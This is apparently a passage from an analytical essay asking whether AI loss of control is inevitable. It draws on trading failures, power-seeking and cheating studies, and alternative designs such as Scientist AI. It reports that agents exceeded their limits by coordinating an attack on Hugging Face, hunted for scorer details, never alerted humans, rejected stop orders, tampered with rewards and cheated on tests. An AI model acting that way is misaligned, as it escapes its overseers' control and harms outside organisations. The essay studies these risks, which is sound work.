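However, AI Impacts observes that people already own software far better than they are at particular tasks and generally don't seem to lose power as a result. A driver who lets a navigation app choose the route still chooses the destination. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of a basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and helps them do more than they could alone. Bales also distinguishes people's ability to build good lives from their influence over how civilisation develops. Delegation could take away that influence while leaving people able to build good lives for a long time, which would make the loss easy to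 miss.

Competition can push people to delegate more than any of them would like. Chin and colleagues summarise work by Jan Kulveit and others on how incentives could gradually pull economies, cultures and states away from what people want. For example, two trading firms might each earn $10 million a year while a person approves every large order. If one firm drops this check, it trades faster and earns $14 million, while its rival's earnings fall to $4 million. If both drop it, accidents leave each with $8 million. Each firm earns more by dropping the check whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn less than if both had kept it.

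### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Traders in financial markets let fast, narrow programs make many decisions years before language-model agents existed. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

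A rule like that makes an algorithm sell faster in a panic. If trading jumps from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000 because everyone is trying to sell, the algorithm's sales jump from 900 a minute to 9,000. The $4.1 billion sale would normally have taken about five hours, according to Posner in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, but it took 20 minutes. Traders carried the disruption into other markets within minutes, as the regulator Bart Chilton described in *Crash Cart* (2010), and the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 990 points, or about 9%.

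At 2:45:28 that afternoon, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. The Dow ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

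Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in five seconds. The pause worked because people had decided in advance when trading should stop and had left a machine to stop it.

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, had no such stop on the program that failed on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to switch it on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter used to stop the function when an order was complete, so the function no longer stopped at that point.

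The router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had chances to intervene. The company's system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't generally read such messages. When trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring program lagged behind the trading. Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. By the time the company stopped the orders, its losses had brought it close to bankruptcy,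 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Neither program was intelligent, sought power or resisted being stopped. Yet Knight's staff couldn't stop their own program for 45 minutes. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Being narrow didn't make the router safe because, unlike a chess program, it could spend real money with every output.

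The two failures are weaker evidence that capability leads to loss of control. A more capable program might have detected that it had already filled the orders. Knight's loss was also well below $1.4 billion, the threshold Stix and colleagues use to separate a deviation from something more serious.

### Limiting and reversing delegation

People choose whether to delegate, and institutions can change the terms of that choice. In June 2010, the SEC approved rules requiring exchanges to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reports. The rules covered all US stock markets, so no exchange could attract business by staying open. A penalty can work the same way. If a regulator fined each of the two imaginary trading firms $5 million for dropping its human check, both would keep it. A firm that dropped the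 check alone would earn $9 million instead of $10 million, and one that dropped it after its rival did would earn $3 million instead of $4 million.

Rules still have to be enforced, however. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking this rule since July 2011, more than a year before the failure. The rule also required each broker's chief executive to certify its controls every year, and Knight's certification for 2012 was defective.

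Stock markets are easier for institutions to control than AI development or warfare. The SEC has authority over every US stock exchange, and most people can wait five minutes to buy a share. No authority has similar power over every AI developer or every army, so a government that wants to keep people in charge of military decisions may fear that a rival won't. AI Impacts notes that AI could also make it faster to detect and respond to problems, much as the exchange's automatic pause did. Such a safeguard helps only if people have decided beforehand what should trigger it.

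Taking a decision back from software also requires someone who can still make it. A brokerage can switch off the software that routes its orders and phone them to other traders for a day. A hospital that lets software schedule its operations could preserve that skill by having staff draw up the schedule by hand one day a month, if it accepts slower work that day.

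## Whether more capable agents have proved harder to control

If control weakens as capability grows, the most capable agents of 2026 should already be harder to direct, correct and stop than weaker ones. Researchers have compared models on this in several tests. Agents also broke into outside organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, which gives some evidence of how they behave in situations nobody planned.

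### A small and a large version of the same model

Models from different companies differ in much more than capability, so comparing two sizes of one model is a cleaner test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compares versions of Qwen3, an open family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

The test used 76 written scenarios that gave a model a reason to avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring or deceive people. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with one of two short instructions. One told the model to put finishing the objective above everything else and encouraged it to keep control of whatever it needed. The other told it to be open about its actions and comply when people overrode it. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed power-seeking.

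The larger model's "Instruct" version, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, gave power-seeking answers 81.69% of the time after the first instruction and 2.82% after the second. The percentages look more precise than they are. They match 71 scored answers for each model, although there were 76 scenarios, so the counts are small:

| Model | Power-seeking answers after the first instruction | Power-seeking answers after the second |
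|---|---|---|
| Small Instruct | 51 of 71 | 3 of 71 |
| Large Instruct | 58 of 71 | 2 of 71 |
| Small Thinking | 58 of 71 | 7 of 71 |
| Large Thinking | 52 of 71 | 3 of 71 |

("Thinking" versions reason at length before they answer.)

The effect of the instruction is far too large to be luck, but the effect of size could be. After the second instruction, the large Instruct model gave one fewer power-seeking answer than the small one, and the large Thinking model gave four fewer. If size made no difference, the Thinking models' ten power-seeking answers would still split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about a third of the time. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points.

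Some of the good behaviour came from models refusing to answer. After the second instruction, the large Instruct model refused 14 scenarios on safety grounds and the small one refused 4.

Hoscilowicz measures steerability by the gap in results between the two instructions. By this measure, the large Instruct model was more steerable than the small one (79 points versus 68), but the large Thinking model was slightly less steerable than its small counterpart (69 versus 72). Training mattered more than size, and versions without any instruction training still gave power-seeking answers about a quarter of the time after the second instruction.

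These results count against the idea that control must weaken with every increase in capability, but only over a modest range. The larger model is far less capable than the best systems of 2026, and neither model could act on its answers. The high scores after the first instruction also measure obedience, since that instruction was more or less a request for power-seeking. If a developer can steer a model this easily, so can an attacker, and anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it.

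### Putting agents in charge of a server

Azarm and colleagues' SysAdmin study, published in July 2026, tested seven models as administrators of a simulated server. Each model worked through a sequence of ten tasks, such as setting up a login service or creating a user account. The researchers ran the sequence ten times per model under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge then looked for actions that gave the model more access, resources or persistence than its task required.

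The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers also told one model to acquire extra privileges and ignore signals to stop. The judge flagged every one of those runs.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for roughly 22 of the 40 cases. At least some of these look more like confusion than ambition. The model could see the names of the tasks in its queue and sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without being asked.

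The researchers published completion rates for five of the seven models. Each range below covers the four sets of instructions, and the last column shows the average score the judge gave each model for resisting a change of goal, where 0 means no resistance.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with power-seeking | Resistance to a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 1.03% | 0.71 |
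| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 0.28% | 0.03 |

The two most capable models in the table have the highest rates of power-seeking, but those rates are only about four and six tasks out of 400. The models differ much more in the last column. Partway through some runs, the researchers sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon its task. The alert included a code mentioned in the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60% and 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a digitally signed message, although the researchers had not set up a system for signing messages.

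This is the clearest case in these tests of more capable models being harder to stop. One innocent explanation is that they doubted the alert, which arrived as an ordinary user's message because the researchers had no way to send Claude a more authoritative one in the middle of a conversation. A good administrator wouldn't shut down a server just because a stranger quoted the right code, and the weaker models may have obeyed only because they didn't consider that the alert might be fake. Developers could deal with this by giving agents a stop order they can verify. Until they do, the order will work only if the agent finds it convincing, so people can't rely on it and would have to shut the machine down from outside.

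The judge also found power-seeking more often when models worked for longer, in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast had a perfect record partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts. This fits MIRI's view that the habits that make an agent useful on long projects also make it harder to control.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a partial exception. It completed the most tasks, but the judge never found it hiding its actions or giving itself greater privileges. When threatened with termination if fewer than 70% of its tests passed, it often went back to repair earlier failures and openly gave staying above the threshold as its reason. Across all seven models, the threat on its own did not increase power-seeking. The judge's uncorrected rate of power-seeking was 1% with the threat and 2% without it.

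The sessions were short, so the test could easily have missed a tendency that develops over days of work. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the runs that the judge had cleared.

### Cheating rates and developers' efforts

Newer models have been tested more on cheating than on power-seeking. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable publicly available models, so cheating does not simply rise with capability.

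A lower cheating rate in a more capable model doesn't show that capability makes models more honest. Developers put different amounts of effort into preventing cheating, and the companies with the best models may also put in the most. Suppose that, without any such effort, a weak model would cheat in 30% of runs and a strong one in 60%. If the strong model's developer cuts its rate to 3% and the other developer does nothing, the strong model will cheat one-tenth as often as the weak one, even though its greater capability had doubled the rate before its developer intervened.

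Which company built a model doesn't fully explain how often it cheats either, since one of the two Google models cheated about eight times as often as the other. Isolating the effect of capability would require training models of several sizes with the same safety methods. The Qwen3 comparison comes closer to this than the tracker does.

However, the dispute over whether loss of control is inevitable is partly about whether developers can prevent it. A highly capable model that almost never cheats is evidence that their work can make a large difference, at least for now and in tests.

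Tests may make a reward-seeking model, such as the later versions of o3, look better behaved than it is, and they can also miss bad behavior. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating, which it counted as any action that the rules prohibited or that went beyond the permitted scope. It had not prompted any model to cheat. An AI monitor reviewed the models' reasoning and actions. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

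According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. In December the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

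### Grading the earlier experiments

Uuk and colleagues graded the quality of the experiments in 19 studies. Their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" summarizes separate verdicts on eight properties that would make it easier for an AI system to escape control. They took these properties from published accounts of how people might lose control, and some studies covered more than one property.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
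|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible |
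| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Three of the authors scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last point. In one study of self-preservation, for example, 16 models faced an artificial crisis in which a harmful act was the only way to protect their goal. This setup may have tested problem-solving as much as any wish to survive.

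A reward-hacking study by Carson Denison and colleagues has a similar weakness but a more troubling result. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In fewer than 1% of trials, the models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it.

Uuk and colleagues do not present their overall verdict as reassurance. Stricter scoring would make six of the eight properties speculative, while more generous scoring would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible and reverse the verdict on situational awareness. Better evidence may never arrive for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet would require letting it try.

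The review is less useful for deciding whether control gets harder as capability rises, because it grades evidence that a property exists and does not compare weaker and stronger models. It also leaves out passive loss of control and covers no model released after mid-2025. One of its verdicts already looks outdated after the events of July 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the program can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

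On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message asking others for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

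The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they thought it might hold clues about how they would be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't submit them because they believed that a scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked.

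METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. The system labeled 97 as expressing interest in the scorer, 21 as expressing interest in helping other agents, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or passwords more generally, often with no clear plan for using them. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, this is some of the best evidence so far for a modest form of instrumental convergence, since agents with a trivial goal gathered access in case it proved useful.

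Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One agent's justification for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account because it would be manipulative, although this agent had apparently found the stolen passwords itself. None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

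The agents' behaviour does not fit a simple drive to survive. Coordinating agents looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it accepted. It already expected to fail, so it had little to lose. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with a larger budget. Such cooperation matters for control because stopping one agent no longer stops the project it was working on.

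At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them noticed that a service had stopped responding, guessed that it was overloaded and decided to wait.

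That ended the attack on Hugging Face, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, in events that the investigation did not cover. The trouble had also begun before 8 July. Agents had been leaving one another messages in June. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the affected system and wiped the messages, but some of the new agents were communicating again about 20 hours after they started running.

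OpenAI had lost control of its agents under the European definition, because it could not reliably direct or correct what they were doing, but not under the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people still had a clear way to regain control. The case is also strong evidence that such agents have situational awareness, since they reasoned about their budgets, about copies of themselves and about who might read the record of their actions.

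About 95% of the agents involved ran on what OpenAI calls a "highly persistent internal model", a research system that it did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not prove that the internal model was more likely to misbehave, because OpenAI withheld some details of how many agents it launched, so outsiders cannot calculate each model's rate of misbehavior.

OpenAI also chose the dates, limited the investigators to seven agreed questions and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves. They did not examine how its behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

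### Other break-ins and an earlier warning

Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, according to ABC7. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Meta described a similar case in early August. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled certain guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so these tests don't show how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

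Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR considered whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

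URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary of METR's work, reports that none of the four companies in the same assessment had observed long-term power-seeking goals in training or in use. It adds that monitoring had gaps and that the methods for detecting such goals might not work on new cases. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a second automated summary, reports that at least 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Of 44 incidents, 25 combined deception with actions people had not authorised.

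Companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without an announcement. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor central to its conclusions. Even so, its finding fits what happened in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered a good deal of power, but as far as anyone has established, they did so for the test they were working on. Agents with that aim can still do a great deal of damage in a week.

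### A falling rate and a growing total

Agents can misbehave in a smaller share of tasks and still do more harm in total. Suppose agents misbehave in one task in 100, and people give them a million tasks a day. If the next generation misbehaves in only one task in 1,000, but people trust it with 100 million tasks a day, the number of tasks in which agents misbehave rises from 10,000 a day to 100,000.

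| | Earlier agents | Later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of misbehaviour | 1% | 0.1% |
| Tasks a day | 1 million | 100 million |
| Incidents a day | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The rate of incidents has fallen tenfold, but the total number has risen tenfold because the agents are used much more. Researchers who test the models can therefore be right that they have become easier to control, even though the problem is getting worse for the people who handle complaints.

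The total also depends on how much harm each incident does:

total harm = rate × number of tasks × average harm per incident

In this example, total harm would stay level only if the average incident became a tenth as harmful. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models may instead find cheating methods that are harder to detect and do more damage, so the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed the same.

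A growing number of incidents can weaken control as well as add to the harm. If a company's staff can investigate 20,000 incidents a day, they can look into everything the earlier agents do wrong, but they would miss at least 80,000 incidents a day with the later agents.

A catastrophe can become more likely even as each task becomes safer, if the number of tasks grows fast enough. Suppose one task in a billion ends in a catastrophe, and people give agents 100 million tasks a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 10%. If the risk per task falls tenfold while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, the yearly chance rises to about 63%.

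These calculations assume that each agent misbehaves independently, but the July agents did not. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. An agent tested alone would have had no message board to find and no other agents to copy. Where agents can communicate, the rate of misbehavior may depend on how many of them are running, and tests of single agents will underestimate it.

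### Evidence for and against inevitability

The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence that loss of control is inevitable, because it depended on a series of choices that people could have made differently. OpenAI told agents to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks and let them share a system through which they could communicate. For the test, it had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking, which METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

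It is better evidence for the claim that control fails by default. None of those decisions was strange. People often set tasks that turn out to be impossible, and agents working for the same company will often share its systems. OpenAI is one of the best-resourced AI developers and had seen a version of the problem days earlier, yet after its first fix, new agents still communicated within a day of starting to run.

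People eventually shut the agents out of Hugging Face, and nobody has reported a case in which agents permanently escaped control. One would expect that record if control is robust, but also if agents are not yet good enough to keep the access they gain, which was METR's view in March. Tracking how long recovery takes, and how much it costs, as agents become more capable would better show which explanation is right. The incidents of 2026 are too few and too different to establish a trend.

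Agents already produce more work than people can easily review. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, and many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they said they could not be confident that they would have noticed.

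## Whether high capability can be had without open-ended agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run commands, reach other people's computers and keep working for days, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can do none of this. If the danger comes from systems that pursue aims over time and can affect much of the world, loss of control is inevitable only if highly capable systems must have both properties. Several researchers have proposed ways to build capable systems that lack at least one of them.

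### Many services in place of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the tasks people build AI to perform, whereas most early writing about superintelligence imagined a single mind pursuing a goal. Drexler expects developers to automate one task after another, including the tasks that make up AI research, until AI services cover nearly everything people want done. Some of these services may be agents, but he denies that progress depends on them. In one of his examples, a translation service could know a great deal about the world and far outperform human translators, yet still produce only translations.

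Drexler argues that people can divide high-level design work into subtasks that don't need an agent. Suppose a company wants a drug that blocks a protein involved in a disease:

1. People choose the protein and specify what the drug must and must not do.
2. One service predicts the protein's shape.
3. A second service proposes 10,000 molecules that might fit it.
4. A third estimates how toxic each molecule would be.
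5. Chemists choose 50 molecules, and a fourth service plans how to make them.
6. A laboratory tests the molecules, and people decide whether to begin another round.

Each drug-discovery service, such as the one that predicts toxicity, receives a file, returns a file and stops. None needs money, an internet connection or a long-term plan. A single agent told to find a drug would do the same work, but it would also decide what to order, whom to pay and when to give up. Unlike the services, it would have an ongoing project that stopping it would interrupt.

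Having people review the work between services adds time. If computing takes one day a round and human review takes two, ten rounds last 30 days instead of 10. But if each round also needs three weeks of laboratory tests, the total is 240 days instead of 220, only 9% longer. Human review therefore slows software development, where everything else is fast, proportionally more than it slows much of medicine.

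Drexler warns that services could still empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He says researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. If the drug company wrote a program that read the test results, chose the next service and ordered more molecules for months without review, the whole system might behave like an agent even though no part of it did. Bounded tasks can also cause harm, as the failure of Knight Capital's order router showed.

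### Systems with short-term goals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman divide AI systems by how far ahead their goals extend. A system with a short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as making a company successful over the next decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Systems with short-term goals can still act, for example by driving cars or trading shares.

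Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if two hypotheses are both true. The first is that a powerful AI system with long-term goals exists, and the second is that in several key fields only systems with long-term goals are powerful. The second matters because humans facing a hostile system would otherwise have help from AI systems with short-term goals, which could, for example, help them write software that is provably secure against many attacks.

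Barak and Edelman doubt the second hypothesis because they think intelligence helps less with longer plans. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who went on to run large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

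The Swedish scores are weak evidence about machines, because they cover a narrow range of ability and companies choose leaders for many other reasons. The weather comparison is better, but an AI system might not need accurate long-range forecasts. It could break into one computer, see what it found there and then choose the next. One reader of the essay objected that an AI system would need only one long-range strategy to work.

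Barak and Edelman's other reason is that long tasks are hard to learn by reinforcement learning. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end and the reward comes only after the last step, the share of attempts that earn any reward is

0.95^H

where H is the number of steps. That is 60% for 10 steps but only 0.6% for 100. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. The obstacle shrinks as models become more reliable. If the chance of a dead end falls to 0.5% a step, 61% of 100-step attempts reach the reward.

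### Short training and long goals

Developers could try to keep AI systems from developing long-term goals by training them only on short tasks. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could accept a low score on one task to write a faulty test that gives it high scores on all its later work. They think this worry is unfounded because training rewards each task separately, not the total.

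Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, the next "blah" is very easy to predict. A model that optimized its total score over a long passage might therefore fill the page with "blah". As one would expect, GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training had rewarded it for predicting one word at a time in text that people had written.

The main reply is that training on short tasks can still produce long-term goals by accident. It may also fail to remove the humanlike goals that language models pick up in pre-training. Suppose one model cares only about today's score, while another cares about something years away and expects developers to retrain it if it scores badly. Both have a reason to do well today. If both solve 95% of their tasks, their scores give no basis for favouring either in training. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about its later training, which suggests that the second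 model isn't purely hypothetical.

Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that such an accident could happen, but they expect preventing it to be easier than aligning a system that developers deliberately give long-term goals. Their main claim is that short-term training won't necessarily produce long-term goals, which is narrower than the reply suggests and consistent with an occasional accident. The reply is a good reason not to trust a system merely because its training tasks were short, but it doesn't show that long-term goals are inevitable.

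### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants to build a highly intelligent system with no goals. In his 2023 post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he wrote that the safest kind of AI he could imagine was one without agency. He, Michael Cohen and others proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and his nonprofit, LawZero, is now developing it.

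The central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is that developers separate facts from claims. If someone has written that a medicine works, the training data record only that they wrote it, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the medicine works. Likewise, a story in which a robot begs for its life would be evidence about what people write rather than an example to imitate.

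The second feature is that the consequences of a prediction can't affect the Predictor's training. LawZero explains the risk of allowing this with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the team's result. He could predict a defeat and then play badly to make it come true. The Predictor can't gain this way because its training scores depend only on a fixed dataset.

A separate program then decides whether to release each answer. In a hypothetical example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the program withholds the answer.

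Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

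The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that R and C are small is hard. The group argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Their example assumes 100 safety decisions for each of 100 users, with 1% of Predictors getting any given decision wrong in the dangerous direction. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

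But errors often have a common cause. If one Predictor in a million had a single flaw that produced all 10,000 errors, R would be at least one in a million, no matter how many decisions the harm required. Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume independence, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Tests could refute the claim that R is small, but tests alone couldn't confirm it.

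Much of Scientist AI is still a plan. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the process that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. These products will first monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

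Even a perfect Predictor could become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which of 100 actions was most likely to make money, have a program carry out that action, and repeat the process. The safety proof covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not what people build around it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the organisation's current research includes such agentic extensions.

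### Leaving out one of three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would let developers build very capable systems as long as no single system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is expert but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. A chatbot with no tools may know a great deal about everything, but it does nothing until someone asks. LawZero similarly distinguishes intelligence, goal-directedness and what a system can affect, and tries to limit the last two.

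Aguirre, who argues for this proposal in *Keep The Future Human*, calls loss of control "extremely likely" if developers go on as they are, in the chapter "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?" He holds a strong form of the default claim but rejects the claim that loss of control is inevitable.

A practical weakness of his proposal is that autonomy is easy to add later. Bengio noted in 2023 that Auto-GPT, a program built around a language model, had already shown how to turn a system with little agency into one that pursues goals. A rule about what AI companies may train would therefore also have to cover what their customers connect to the finished model.

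### Why developers build agents anyway

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete systems limited to giving advice, for two reasons. Agents can learn more because they choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. They can also earn more because nobody has to approve and carry out each step.

A system that chooses its own tests can learn from far fewer of them than one that relies on random tests. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a compound among 1,024 possible levels. A system that chooses each dose can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it needs 10 tests. A system that learns from doses picked at random would need about 1,500 tests on average before it had results for both the lowest toxic dose and the one just below it.

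But the system that halves the range isn't an open-ended agent, because it only chooses numbers between 1 and 1,024 and stops after ten choices. AlphaZero also generated its own training data by playing itself, but it could affect nothing outside the game. The argument about learning shows that systems benefit from choosing actions, but not that they need access to bank accounts or other people's computers.

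The argument about earnings is harder to answer because competition can push companies to drop human review, as it did in the example of the two imaginary trading firms. In 2023, Bengio expected companies fighting for market share and armies preparing for cyberwar to give their systems more autonomy for similar reasons.

Events since then support him. By February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues were describing the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents. A year later, all four companies that METR assessed were using agents internally. The companies didn't give agents up after the break-ins of summer 2026, though Bengio wrote that September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that agents had done things that would count as crimes if a person had done them.

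This record shows what companies prefer under present prices, laws and competition, but not whether they could have built capable systems another way, because nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives. Even LawZero's new public funding is small next to the budgets of the largest AI companies.

### General and specialised models in protein design

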